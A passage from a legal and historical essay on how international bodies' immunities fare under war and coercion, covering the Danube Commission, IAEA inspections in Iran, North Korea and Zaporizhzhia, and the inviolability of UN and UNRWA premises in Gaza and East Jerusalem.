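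The new commission was much weaker than the old one. It could set common standards, recommend works and publish charts, but the states along the river kept their own police and customs. Separate administrations ran the most difficult stretches, with Romania and the Soviet Union managing the river's mouth and Romania and Yugoslavia managing the Iron Gates gorge. The convention gave the commission's members and authorized officers diplomatic immunity and made its buildings and archives inviolable. These protections were fairly ordinary, and a commission with so little power was unlikely to need more.

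### Whether the 1921 convention was still in force

Britain argued that nobody could alter the 1921 convention without the consent of all its signatories. Article 7 supported this for the European Commission, since Romania signed at Belgrade but Britain, France and Italy did not. Kunz also cites Article 42, which gave every signatory the right to be invited to any conference on revising the convention.

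Vyshinsky replied that the convention was void because Britain and France had violated it. He also argued that the Western powers had already accepted a fresh start in 1946, when the foreign ministers agreed to draw up a new convention without mentioning the old one. In response to the British proposal to ask a court, he said that the International Court of Justice could not review decisions by the foreign ministers or the conference. Time adds that he called law "the instrument of politics" and thought the court's judges could not be impartial.

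His argument from the 1946 decision was the stronger one, but governments that agree to negotiate a new treaty usually keep the old one in case the talks fail. The decision also could not end the rights of Belgium, Greece and Italy, which had signed in 1921 and had no part in the decision. The argument from breach was weaker, because only parties to a treaty can invoke its breach, and the Soviet Union was not a party.

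Vyshinsky could have made more of how the Western powers had treated Russia. Russia had belonged to the European Commission under the treaty of 1856, but the victors of the First World War left it out of the restored commission. The powers that founded the commission in 1856 had also wanted there to be a commission of riverside states eventually, which was roughly what the Soviet draft proposed. These points supported a Soviet claim to a seat and a case for reform, but they did not entitle the Soviet Union and its allies to cancel British and French rights.

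The supplementary protocol to the Belgrade convention avoided claiming any such power. It merely "noted" that the old regime and the treaties behind it were "no longer in force", as if they had already lapsed. Kunz calls this a flagrant violation of international law. The charge applies most strongly to Romania, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, because their governments had joined in concluding the 1921 convention. The Soviet Union had never accepted that convention, so it was not itself in breach when it helped other states break it.

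Kunz also criticizes the Western powers for agreeing to an invitation list that left out Belgium, Greece and Italy. The American draft had the same defect, because it too would have abolished both old commissions and could have taken effect without those three countries' consent.

On 15 November 1949, a few days after the new commission met at Galatz in Romania, the United States, Britain and France sent parallel notes denying that the Belgrade convention had any valid international effect. In its note, printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé of the Soviet Union (Bazykin)* (1949), the United States said that the 1921 convention remained in force for the entire river, although it had never joined that convention and had no seat under it.

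### The old commission's property, debts and pensions

The protocol also transferred all the European Commission's property to the new administration at the river's mouth, and so to Romania and the Soviet Union. It cancelled the Commission's debts to Britain, France, Russia and other states, without compensation. It cancelled the International Commission's debts too, and divided that commission's property between the new Danube Commission and the administration at the Iron Gates.

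Any immunities the European Commission had kept did not protect it in Romania, where the host government was one of those taking its property. But the commission continued to exist in Rome, with its own assets, long after the protocol had declared its regime ended. Some time after 1965, France, Italy and Britain agreed to divide its remaining assets. Their *Agreement relating to the transfer and distribution of the assets* also covered the pensions of the commission's former Romanian employees and safeguards for Greece, a former member, against any claims.

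In a separate settlement with Romania, the commission in Rome agreed to hand over 50.856 kilograms of fine gold, and Romania gave up all claims against it, including those of the former employees. Romania thus dealt with the commission as an existing legal body, although it had signed away the commission's property in 1948.

### Control of the river

The Western powers had won almost the same legal argument thirty years earlier. In May 1918 Germany and Austria-Hungary imposed a peace treaty on Romania that replaced the European Commission with a body that excluded Britain and France. The Allies protested that this required the consent of every party to the earlier treaties. After winning the war that November, they used the armistice to make Germany abandon the change, but Kunz notes that in 1948 they could only protest.

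By then the Soviet Union hardly needed the convention to control shipping. It had set up companies in Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia, each with a Soviet general manager, and these companies dominated the local fleets and most of the useful docks. The convention opened the river to ships of all nations on equal terms, but a foreign captain still needed an agreement with one of these companies to unload. The China Mail's *The Danube Farce Over* (1948) reported that British and French influence on the river had been negligible since the end of the war.

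Britain and France gained little by refusing to sign the 1948 convention. Inaction had been enough to save the BIS, but on the Danube the Soviet side needed only six ratifications to bring the convention into force. It had them by 11 May 1949, and it already held the riverbanks, the ports and the old commission's buildings.

Soviet control also had limits. Time wrote that the treaty gave the Soviet Union control of the river as far upstream as Ulm, but American troops were in that part of Germany and in part of Austria. The United States refused to recognize the new commission's authority in the ports it held. The Danube was therefore divided where the armies had stopped, regardless of either treaty. Traffic between the two parts had been deadlocked since 1945, and Cannon told the conference that hundreds of ships were idle.

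### New members and the exclusion of Russia

The commission later moved to Budapest, and in 1964 it made an agreement with Hungary about its headquarters there. Austria joined after regaining its independence, and Germany after the Cold War. Croatia, Moldova, Serbia and Slovakia also became members as borders changed, but Britain and France never returned. Russia remained a member after the Soviet Union broke up, although it no longer bordered the Danube. Ukraine, whose separate vote in 1948 had served Soviet interests, was now a member as an independent state.

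Ukraine chaired the Danube Commission when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. At an extraordinary session on 17 March, the commission rejected the credentials of all Russian representatives and barred them from every meeting until peace and Ukraine's territorial integrity were restored (Danube Commission, 2022). It also questioned whether a country that does not border the Danube could remain a party to the convention. Ukrainian News reported that the decision also provided for dismissing Russian citizens from the commission's staff.

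The convention has no clause on expelling a member, and Russia was still legally a member. In December 2023 the commission called on Russia to leave by 29 February 2024, citing its attacks on the Ukrainian part of the lower Danube. Russia did not leave, and from 1 March, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kuleba*, the other members no longer considered themselves bound by the convention in their relations with Russia. Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister, called this an expulsion. According to the Odessa Journal, he also said the commission had fined Russia for not paying its contributions since 2022, the first such fine in the commission's history.

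The members had a better legal case than the signatories of 1948, because they left the convention in force among themselves and accused Russia of breaching it by attacking the ports and shipping the treaty was meant to serve. If they all agreed, they could rely on the rule on material breach. The argument that Russia has no bank on the Danube is less certain. The convention defines a Danubian state as one on the river, and the Soviet Union had used that rule to shut out Britain and France. But Russia could answer that the other members had accepted its membership for some thirty years even though it had no bank.

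The lower Danube remained unsafe for shipping after Russia's exclusion. The commission has since told its secretariat to keep a register of war damage there until the war ends, to publish it, and to send the data to the Council of Europe and the European Union.

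## International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under war and coercion

IAEA inspectors check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and only that state can let them in. The agency therefore cannot shut out a difficult member and keep working, as the Danube Commission could with Russia because its other members still had a river to manage. In a war, the inspectors may be in physical danger, and the state may refuse them access or no longer trust the agency with what they find. Immunities address only a small part of these problems.

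### What inspectors may do

A safeguards agreement is a treaty that lets the IAEA verify a state's nuclear material. Iran's took effect on 15 May 1974, and the IAEA published it that year as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country and lasts as long as Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

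The system works like an audit. Iran keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports every change to the agency. Inspectors compare the accounts with the reports, take their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The agency then calculates how much material is unaccounted for. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, in time for governments to react. Its target for highly enriched uranium is to detect the loss within one month.

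On a routine visit in Iran, inspectors may see the records but enter only the "strategic points" that Iran and the agency have agreed on in advance. They normally give at least a day's or a week's notice, depending on the facility, and Iranian officials may accompany them. To look elsewhere, the agency must ask for a special inspection, which needs Iran's agreement. If Iran refuses, the agency can seek arbitration, or its 35-nation Board of Governors can declare the matter urgent and call on Iran to act. Iran also approves every inspector by name and may object to one at any time.

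### What immunity adds

Article 10 of Iran's safeguards agreement gives inspectors the same immunities as the agency's 1959 agreement. During a mission and on the way there and back, officials may not arrest inspectors or seize their baggage and papers. Nobody can sue or prosecute inspectors for their official acts, even after they leave the job. They may send coded messages and sealed bags, and the host country may not expel them for doing their work. Because Article 10 is part of the safeguards agreement, Iran would owe inspectors these protections even if it withdrew from the 1959 agreement.

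Immunity from arrest stops officials from detaining an inspector, but it does not oblige them to let him into a nuclear site. The IAEA's immunities agreement comes closest to helping with entry in its rule on visas, which states must deal with "as speedily as possible". Iran's safeguards agreement is stricter and obliges Iran to grant a visa to every inspector it has approved. But a visa only lets an inspector into the country, and a guard who then keeps him out of an enrichment plant does not breach his immunity from arrest.

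| Problem | What the agreements provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to inspectors | No arrest or detention; the same help as diplomats in getting home during a crisis | Bombs and drones; states that have not accepted the 1959 agreement |
| Refusal of access | Visas; no expulsion for official acts; agreed rights to inspect | A way to enter when the state refuses |
| Distrust of the data | Inviolable papers and archives; the agency's duty of secrecy | Information that the agency may lawfully give to its Board |

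The protections for people and papers were most useful in Baghdad in September 1991. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council had made it accept inspectors with much wider powers than a safeguards agreement gives. A team led by David Kay, an American working for the IAEA, found records of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi forces refused to let the 44 inspectors leave with the documents. The team stayed in the car park for four days, giving interviews by satellite telephone, until Iraq gave way under pressure from the Security Council.

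Iraq was willing to let the inspectors go if they left the papers behind, so the dispute was about evidence as much as about people. The 1959 agreement makes any documents the agency holds inviolable, even those it does not own. This rule gave the team a good reason to refuse, but the inspectors also had the backing of a coalition that had defeated Iraq only months earlier. Without that backing, they might have had to choose between giving up the documents and being held much longer.

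### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, after a long dispute over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the attacks affected seven facilities containing nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor.

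The agency stopped its inspections as soon as the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. Danger had therefore already interrupted the inspections when Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. The inspectors' immunities could not protect them from that danger, since immunities concern arrest and lawsuits. Neither Israel nor the United States had accepted the 1959 agreement, so it did not protect the inspectors or any agency seals and cameras in the bombed plants.

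Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He cited earlier resolutions of the agency's General Conference, which describe an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of international law and the agency's statute. Those resolutions protect the facilities, and they protect inspectors only indirectly.

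The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) cites the agency's view that the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. No inspector has seen the uranium since the attacks. Iran may have moved it, or some of it may be under rubble.

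Iran had also told the agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors visit. The agency cancelled the visit when the attacks began, and in November it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

### The Cairo agreement

Grossi maintained that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but he offered to discuss inspection methods that took account of its security concerns. On 9 September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran promised to report on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", and the agency would continue to give notice of inspections at the facilities that had not been bombed.

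Grossi and Araghchi soon disagreed about what they had signed. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, reported that Grossi told the Board the agreement covered "all facilities and installations in Iran". Araghchi appeared to dispute that the agreement gave inspectors access to all of them, according to The New Region, a news site in Iraqi Kurdistan.

Under Article 76(d) of the safeguards agreement, if Iran decides that "unusual circumstances" require longer limits on access, it and the agency must promptly arrange for the agency to do its job within those limits. Bombed buildings and the threat of more bombing surely qualify. But the article only lets Iran limit inspections, not stop them altogether or delay the arrangements indefinitely.

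By Iran's count, the agency carried out eleven inspections between late August and 11 November 2025, all at facilities that the June attacks had missed. Iran also told the agency that any cooperation depended on the country's Supreme National Security Council. On 20 November the agency's Board demanded full implementation of safeguards and information about the enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

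The Board was asking for what Iran was already obliged to provide, but its timing was unfortunate. Inspectors were slowly getting into more sites, and the resolution gave Iranian opponents of the Cairo agreement a reason to end it. However, in two months under the agreement, the agency had not received a report on the bombed sites or visited any of them, and it needed these most.

### The second war and the referral

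Most of the chronology for 2026 comes from the agency's confidential report of 13 November, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 2 February Iran told the agency that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally inapplicable and practically impossible. That month, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to see the material, and Iran refused.

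The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency again stopped its inspections. Inspectors first returned at the start of June, to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Grossi said at the time that Iran was deciding which sites they could visit, according to Iran International.

Iran's safety argument was stronger than its legal one. An inspector cannot safely enter an unstable building that may hold leaking uranium compounds, or stay near a likely target. But the safeguards agreement lasts as long as Iran remains in the NPT, and its clause on unusual circumstances suggests that the drafters expected it to continue in difficult times. The International Law Commission's articles on war and treaties do not cover such agreements, so they do not settle the question. Safety also does not explain why Iran turned inspectors away from the Tehran Research Reactor in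 the summer of 2026. The June 2025 attacks had missed the reactor, and inspectors had visited it in autumn 2025.

By then, access had become something to bargain with. On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, under the agency's supervision, as part of a final agreement. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until there was an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Iran had already cancelled the Cairo agreement, which was much like such a protocol.

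The Board repeated its finding of non-compliance on 10 June, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. On 9 September it voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), 23 states voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. According to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, the remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. The Board had last reported Iran in 2006.

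Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, the Board may refer Iran to the Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that Iran has diverted no nuclear material. It therefore did not need proof that Iran was building a bomb. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Iran cannot take the question to arbitration, because the agreement excludes Article 19 findings from the disputes that can be arbitrated. But the referral has little effect unless the Council acts. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work in 2006 and later imposed sanctions, but in 2026 Russia and China can veto any such step.

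The referral did not reopen any sites. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors worked only at Bushehr, in September and October. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) dates one visit to 12–15 September and wrongly calls it the only one since the 2025 strikes. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 per cent, so inspectors there can learn almost nothing about the missing stock.

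Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for about eighteen months. He proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards the inspectors' return. In October he had told the Security Council that going back to the Cairo agreement might help. Iran declined for the moment to discuss resuming inspections, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's terms had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The danger remained, as American aircraft had struck an Iranian missile site the day before the Board met.

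On 29 November Eslami added another condition, saying that the agency could not demand to inspect threatened or bombed facilities while it was "unwilling to condemn military attacks", according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The safeguards agreement does not make inspections depend on what the agency says about a war.

### Whether inspection data could reach an attacker

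Iran distrusts the agency partly because of who may receive its inspection data. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement forbids the agency to give that data to any state, organization or person, except that it may give the Board specific information needed to carry out the agreement. The United States sits on the Board. If inspectors found the enriched uranium and Grossi told the Board where it was, he could be giving a target to a government that had already bombed Iran and could pass the location to Israel.

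The Board made this worry more concrete in November 2025, when it passed the resolution that led Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement. In it, the Board asked Grossi to report on the uranium's location, as well as its quantity, chemical form and enrichment. Confidential reports to the Board also tend to become public. News agencies obtained those of June and November 2026, and Tabnak printed the second at length.

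Iran had complained about the disclosure of confidential information long before the bombing. In a note carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2014), it said that an IAEA report had published "numerous confidential technical details". The accusations have become harsher since the attacks. Mehr News Agency's *گروسی* (2026), for example, refers to leaks of confidential information to Israel but gives no evidence for them.

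Araghchi has made a different charge, that the agency gives attackers political cover. In a letter to Board members in June 2026, he noted that the 2025 strikes had begun less than 24 hours after the Board's resolution, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Israel must have planned such a large operation well before the vote, so the resolution can hardly have caused the attack, but it may have made the attack easier to justify.

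Grossi has rejected the accusation that the agency helped the attackers. "No one can believe that any military activity will be triggered" by an agency report, he told reporters in October 2025, as quoted by Massoud in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*. His reply answers Araghchi better than the worry about locations, since a report can help someone choose a target without causing the war. The European Union defended the agency's work as "professional, independent and impartial" in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). Speaking for the United States, Britain, France and Germany, the American ambassador told the Board that "safeguards obligations are not optional". He is right about the law, but his government's part in the bombing makes it harder for him to reassure Iran about the data.

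Immunity protects the agency's archives from seizure by a state, but it cannot resolve Iran's concern about what the agency may lawfully share with its own members. Any inspectorate, including one that inspected AI developers, would have the same problem if its governing board included rivals of the state under inspection.

The safeguards agreement offers a partial remedy. Under Article 8, Iran can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information in Iran, without sending it to Vienna. The agency could treat the uranium's location similarly and tell the Board only how much its inspectors had verified. Article 5 supports this, because it limits what the Board receives to what is necessary. An attacker might still follow the inspectors' vehicles by satellite, but Iran's argument is a much better reason for careful reporting than for keeping inspectors away from the uranium.

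### North Korea's expulsions

North Korea went much further than Iran, which has kept some inspections going and remains in the NPT. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the IAEA soon suspected that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency requested a special inspection of two sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision but left the IAEA in 1994. Under a deal between North Korea and the United States, inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to check that its reactor and other plants remained shut.

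When the deal collapsed in December 2002, North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The following month it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another agreement, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out a second test that May.

The 1959 agreement's rule against expelling officials for their work offers little help here. The agreement stops applying to a state that leaves the agency, and even a member could argue that it was ending the whole mission, not punishing any inspector for his work. That would be a poor argument, since the inspectors were there only to inspect, but the agency would need months to get an opinion from the International Court of Justice, and by then the government could have moved the material.

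North Korea was able to end the inspections without harming or arresting anyone, and the agency's member states had no effective response. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action against it until 2006, after it had tested missiles. In Iran, inspectors still visit Bushehr, but those visits do not reveal what has happened to the enriched uranium.

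### The mission at Zaporizhzhia

At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, the agency's staff have more access and are in more danger. Russian forces captured the plant in March 2022, and the agency has kept a small team there since that September. The team watches for threats to the plant's safety, a different job from checking for diverted uranium. The agency needs the cooperation of both armies to bring replacements for the team through the war zone.

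In December 2024, during one of these rotations, a drone hit an agency vehicle, badly damaging it but injuring nobody. Fighting forced the agency to postpone the next rotation, due in February 2025, so the team stayed several extra weeks. Their replacements arrived in early March through Russian-held territory. Ukraine objected to this route because it did not want to support Russia's claim to the area.

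An inspector's immunity covers travel to a mission as well as the mission itself, but it protects only against arrest, seizure and legal action. Protection from drones requires each army to promise to hold its fire, and commanders to know where the convoy is. Even then, the choice of route has political consequences. Ukraine had a reason to oppose the available route, although it was not trying to keep the agency out.

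The agency has also used local ceasefires to protect the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which depends on diesel generators to keep its fuel cool when it loses all outside power. Grossi told the Board that this happened on 8 November 2026 for the 27th time in the war, according to the Turkish news report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*. The plant had ten external power lines before the war and only one when he spoke. Crews repaired another during the eighth local ceasefire in October, but fighting damaged it again, and the agency was negotiating a ninth ceasefire.

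Russia wants the agency to name those responsible for attacks on the plant. Alexei Likhachev, head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, told the agency's General Conference in September 2026 that it should do more than record the attacks (Dünya, *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, 2026). This resembles Eslami's demand that the agency condemn the strikes on Iran. Grossi would take a risk by agreeing to either demand, because the agency needs the cooperation of whichever government he blames. But if he never names an attacker, the side under attack has reason to doubt that the agency is impartial.

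Russia and Ukraine have both let the mission continue despite these complaints, probably because a nuclear accident at Zaporizhzhia could harm either of them and because each wants the other's conduct on record. Iran has less to gain from letting inspectors look for its enriched uranium. As long as nobody outside the country knows where the uranium is, an attacker cannot be sure of destroying it.

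## Attacks on United Nations premises and their occupation

Unlike the IAEA, which could withdraw its inspectors from Iran when the bombing began, the United Nations Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees (UNRWA) could not withdraw from Gaza. Before the war that began in October 2023, it ran 288 schools there and was the main provider of basic services. Its buildings were in the middle of the fighting, and many were full of people seeking shelter. The 1946 convention makes UN premises inviolable but does not mention war, so lawyers disagree about how far that protection holds in combat.

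### Inviolability and the law of war

Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, a school or an office is normally a civilian object, which armies may not attack. It can lose that protection if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An army may also damage a civilian building while attacking a lawful target nearby, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

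The 1946 convention has none of these exceptions. The UN therefore holds that a strike on its premises can comply with the law of war and still breach the convention. Miguel de Serpa Soares, then its chief lawyer, defended this view in a March 2024 speech (UN Office of Legal Affairs, 2024). He said he had found no practice suggesting that an armed conflict displaces the convention, though he accepted that general international law might excuse a breach in some circumstances. The UN's written statement to the International Court of Justice a year later, quoted in *The inviolability of the United Nations in armed conflicts* (Mageste Castelar Campos, 2026), called inviolability "absolute" and added that even the Secretary-General cannot waive it.

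Other lawyers reply that the law of war is more specific and so takes precedence in combat. They see inviolability as a rule about police raids and court orders, and say a commander choosing targets cannot realistically apply it. The Lieber Institute's *Damage to UN Premises in Armed Conflict* adds an argument from the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The statute makes it a crime to attack UN facilities only while they are entitled to the protection of civilian objects. But this determines when a soldier is criminally liable, which is a narrower question than what the soldier's government owes the UN.

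Mageste Castelar Campos argues that the law of war and the inviolability of UN premises have different purposes and apply side by side. The law of war protects people from the effects of fighting, while inviolability protects the UN's independence from governments. On this view, an army that attacks a UN school from which an armed group is firing may comply with the law of war, but its government is still responsible to the UN for the damage. Holding the government responsible doesn't require treating the commander as a criminal, which makes the view more workable.

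*UN Premises as “Cities of Refuge”* (Shraga, 2015) finds that the law of war does not adequately protect UN buildings and that inviolability is irrelevant. Shraga proposes an agreement, which would include Israel and the UN, to give the buildings special protection like that of hospitals and places of worship. Commanders would then have a rule written for combat, but the UN would concede that the convention does not already protect its buildings in combat.

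### The advisory opinion of October 2025

In December 2024, after Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had toward the UN and other organizations in the occupied Palestinian territory. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) reproduces the court's answer of 22 October 2025.

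The court first had to decide whether UN immunities applied there at all. The Charter grants them "in the territory of each of its Members", but Palestine is not a member, and the court does not regard Gaza, the West Bank or East Jerusalem as Israeli territory. It found that an occupier that controls territory must respect the UN's immunities there. Israel therefore does not have the same freedom to decide alone whether to admit a UN agency to occupied territory as it has on its own territory.

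Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026), a post by the researcher Kunyang Li, agrees with this result but considers the reasoning fragile, because there is almost no earlier case law on UN immunities outside a member's territory. Li would add arguments from what states have done, such as Israel's 1967 agreement that the 1946 convention would govern its relations with UNRWA. This agreement is a firmer basis for asserting immunity against Israel, but the argument would help less against an occupier that had made no such agreement.

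On the main dispute, the court held that the Charter and the convention "do not cease to operate in the context of armed conflict". UNRWA's schools and clinics count as UN premises if they serve its mandate. If the UN loses control of a building during fighting, it decides whether the building is still UN premises, and a state needs "the most compelling reasons" to disagree. The court gave no example of such reasons.

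The court then wrote that military damage to UN premises "may amount to a violation" of the convention. Mageste Castelar Campos thinks "may" more likely refers to excuses such as the UN's consent than to an exception for military necessity. He points out that the court did not mention proportionality in this passage, though it probably would have if the law of war set the limits.

Li criticizes the court for not being firmer, and claims that the vast majority of states making written submissions treated inviolability as absolute and that none disagreed. But Li's post lists only 18 of the 45 participants that submitted written statements, and the court recorded two participants who argued that security concerns could justify limits on immunity. The opinion therefore settles that the convention applies in war, but is less clear about which strikes breach it.

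The judges voted ten to one for each of the findings on immunities. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025), the dissenter, Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, thought immunities cover only the proper exercise of the UN's functions. She also thought the court had given too little weight to Israel's claim that Hamas had infiltrated UNRWA. In her view, Israel was exercising its sovereign rights when it banned the agency from its territory.

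Several judges disagreed about the scope of a related Charter duty to give the UN "every assistance in any action" it takes. Sebutinde limited this duty to enforcement action authorized by the Security Council. Judges Abraham and Cleveland limited it to UN actions that legally bind the member, while Judges Xue and Charlesworth extended it to the actions of every UN organ. The scope matters for UNRWA because the General Assembly created it, and most Assembly resolutions are not binding. Even if a state has no duty to actively assist UNRWA, it must still not interfere with its premises.

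Judge Gómez Robledo wanted the court to address the consequences of Israel's violations. The Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were, so the court did not rule on whether Israel had broken them, though it said Israel's conduct raised "serious concerns". The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel* reports that Israel's Foreign Ministry rejected the opinion as an attempt to impose political measures.

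### Gaza

The UN had already investigated Israeli attacks on its premises in earlier wars. A board of inquiry appointed by the Secretary-General examined the fighting of December 2008 and January 2009. It concluded that Israeli attacks on UNRWA premises had breached their inviolability, and that military expediency could not override it. Another board examined the 2014 war. Shraga reads both boards as having held Israel responsible, expressly or by implication.

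The damage since October 2023 has been far greater. By early September 2025, UNRWA had reported 907 incidents affecting its premises and the people inside them, and armed conflict had affected 312 of its installations. At least 845 people sheltering in its buildings had died and 2,554 had been injured. The United Nations counted 366 of its own personnel killed in Gaza by 20 August 2025, all but six of them from UNRWA. A ceasefire followed, but Hadja Lahbib, the European commissioner for crisis management, said that an Israeli attack killed another UNRWA worker on 23 November 2026, according to TRT Haber's *AB'den İsrail'e UNRWA'nın faaliyetlerine izin verme çağrısı*.

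These totals do not show how many strikes were unlawful. If inviolability is absolute, an investigator mainly needs to know who hit the building. If legality depends on the law of war, the investigator also needs to know what was inside and nearby, and what the attackers believed at the time.

Israel alleges that Hamas fighters operated from UNRWA schools "as a matter of course". It also claims that at least 1,462 of the agency's employees in Gaza, nearly 12 per cent, belonged to Hamas or other armed groups. UN internal investigators examined 19 employees whom Israel accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. They found that nine might have been involved, and the UN dismissed them. They found insufficient or no evidence against the other ten. Hit 96.7's *World Court says Israel must ensure basic needs in Gaza are met* (2025) reports that Israel later said it had killed a Hamas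 commander whom UNRWA confirmed as an employee.

An independent panel also reviewed UNRWA's procedures for staying neutral. It judged them more developed than those of similar organizations, but found that some staff had publicly expressed political views and that some schools used textbooks with problematic content. The panel recommended 50 measures.

The International Court of Justice considered nine dismissals too little evidence against an agency with more than 17,000 employees in the territory, and found that Israel had not substantiated its claim about wider membership. That is a fair judgement about the agency as a whole. But neither the investigation of the 19 employees nor the review of procedures tried to establish whether fighters were using a particular school when Israel struck it, and the court did not examine individual strikes. Israel's allegations about specific buildings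 therefore remain largely untested.

The convention has its own procedure for suspected abuse. The UN must cooperate with the authorities, which may include waiving an official's immunity, and any remaining dispute goes to the International Court of Justice. The court held that a member may not revoke immunity on its own assessment, though Israel has some reason to distrust a process in which the UN investigates itself. Immunity covers only official acts, so it would be a poor defence for anyone who took part in the attack of 7 October.

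Israel also restricted the UN's work without entering its buildings. From 2 March to 18 May 2025 it let no aid into Gaza, saying Hamas was stealing supplies. The convention exempts goods for the UN's official use from import restrictions, and the court said denying this exemption would breach Israel's obligations. UNRWA kept working in Gaza with around 12,000 local employees, but Israel did not let the agency's international staff in.

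### The loss of the East Jerusalem compound

The dispute over UNRWA's headquarters in East Jerusalem had little to do with combat. In May 2024 the Israel Land Authority ordered the agency to leave the site within 30 days, according to JNS's *Work begins to convert former UNRWA HQ into IDF site* (2026). The authority said UNRWA was occupying state land without its consent and demanded 27 million shekels (about $7 million) in back payments.

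Israel's parliament passed its two laws on 28 October 2024. One ended the 1967 arrangement and barred Israeli officials from any contact with UNRWA. The other banned the agency from operating in Israel's sovereign territory, which Israel considers to include East Jerusalem. Both took effect on 30 January 2025, and UNRWA had to leave the compound. The ban on contact affected the agency's work well beyond Jerusalem, since a relief agency needs officials to issue visas and let its vehicles through. UNRWA said Israel had also expelled the agency's international staff from the West Bank.

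Israel began demolishing the headquarters in January 2026, three months after the advisory opinion. In May the government approved plans for an army museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister on the site. Conversion work started on 18 October. JNS's *Katz* (2026) reports that on 1 December the minister, Israel Katz, posted photographs and said his ministry was moving quickly to demolish and replace the compound. Lahbib told a meeting on UNRWA that the demolition had breached the 1946 convention.

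UNRWA lost other sites that summer. The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute* reports that the city disputed the agency's account of a takeover in Shuafat and planned to open schools at the site. On 25 August Israeli forces entered the Kalandia Training Centre, a vocational college, on the orders of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, according to The National's *Israel swoops on UNRWA training centre in East Jerusalem* (2026). In Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026), a senior UNRWA official called the college the agency's last major facility in the city.

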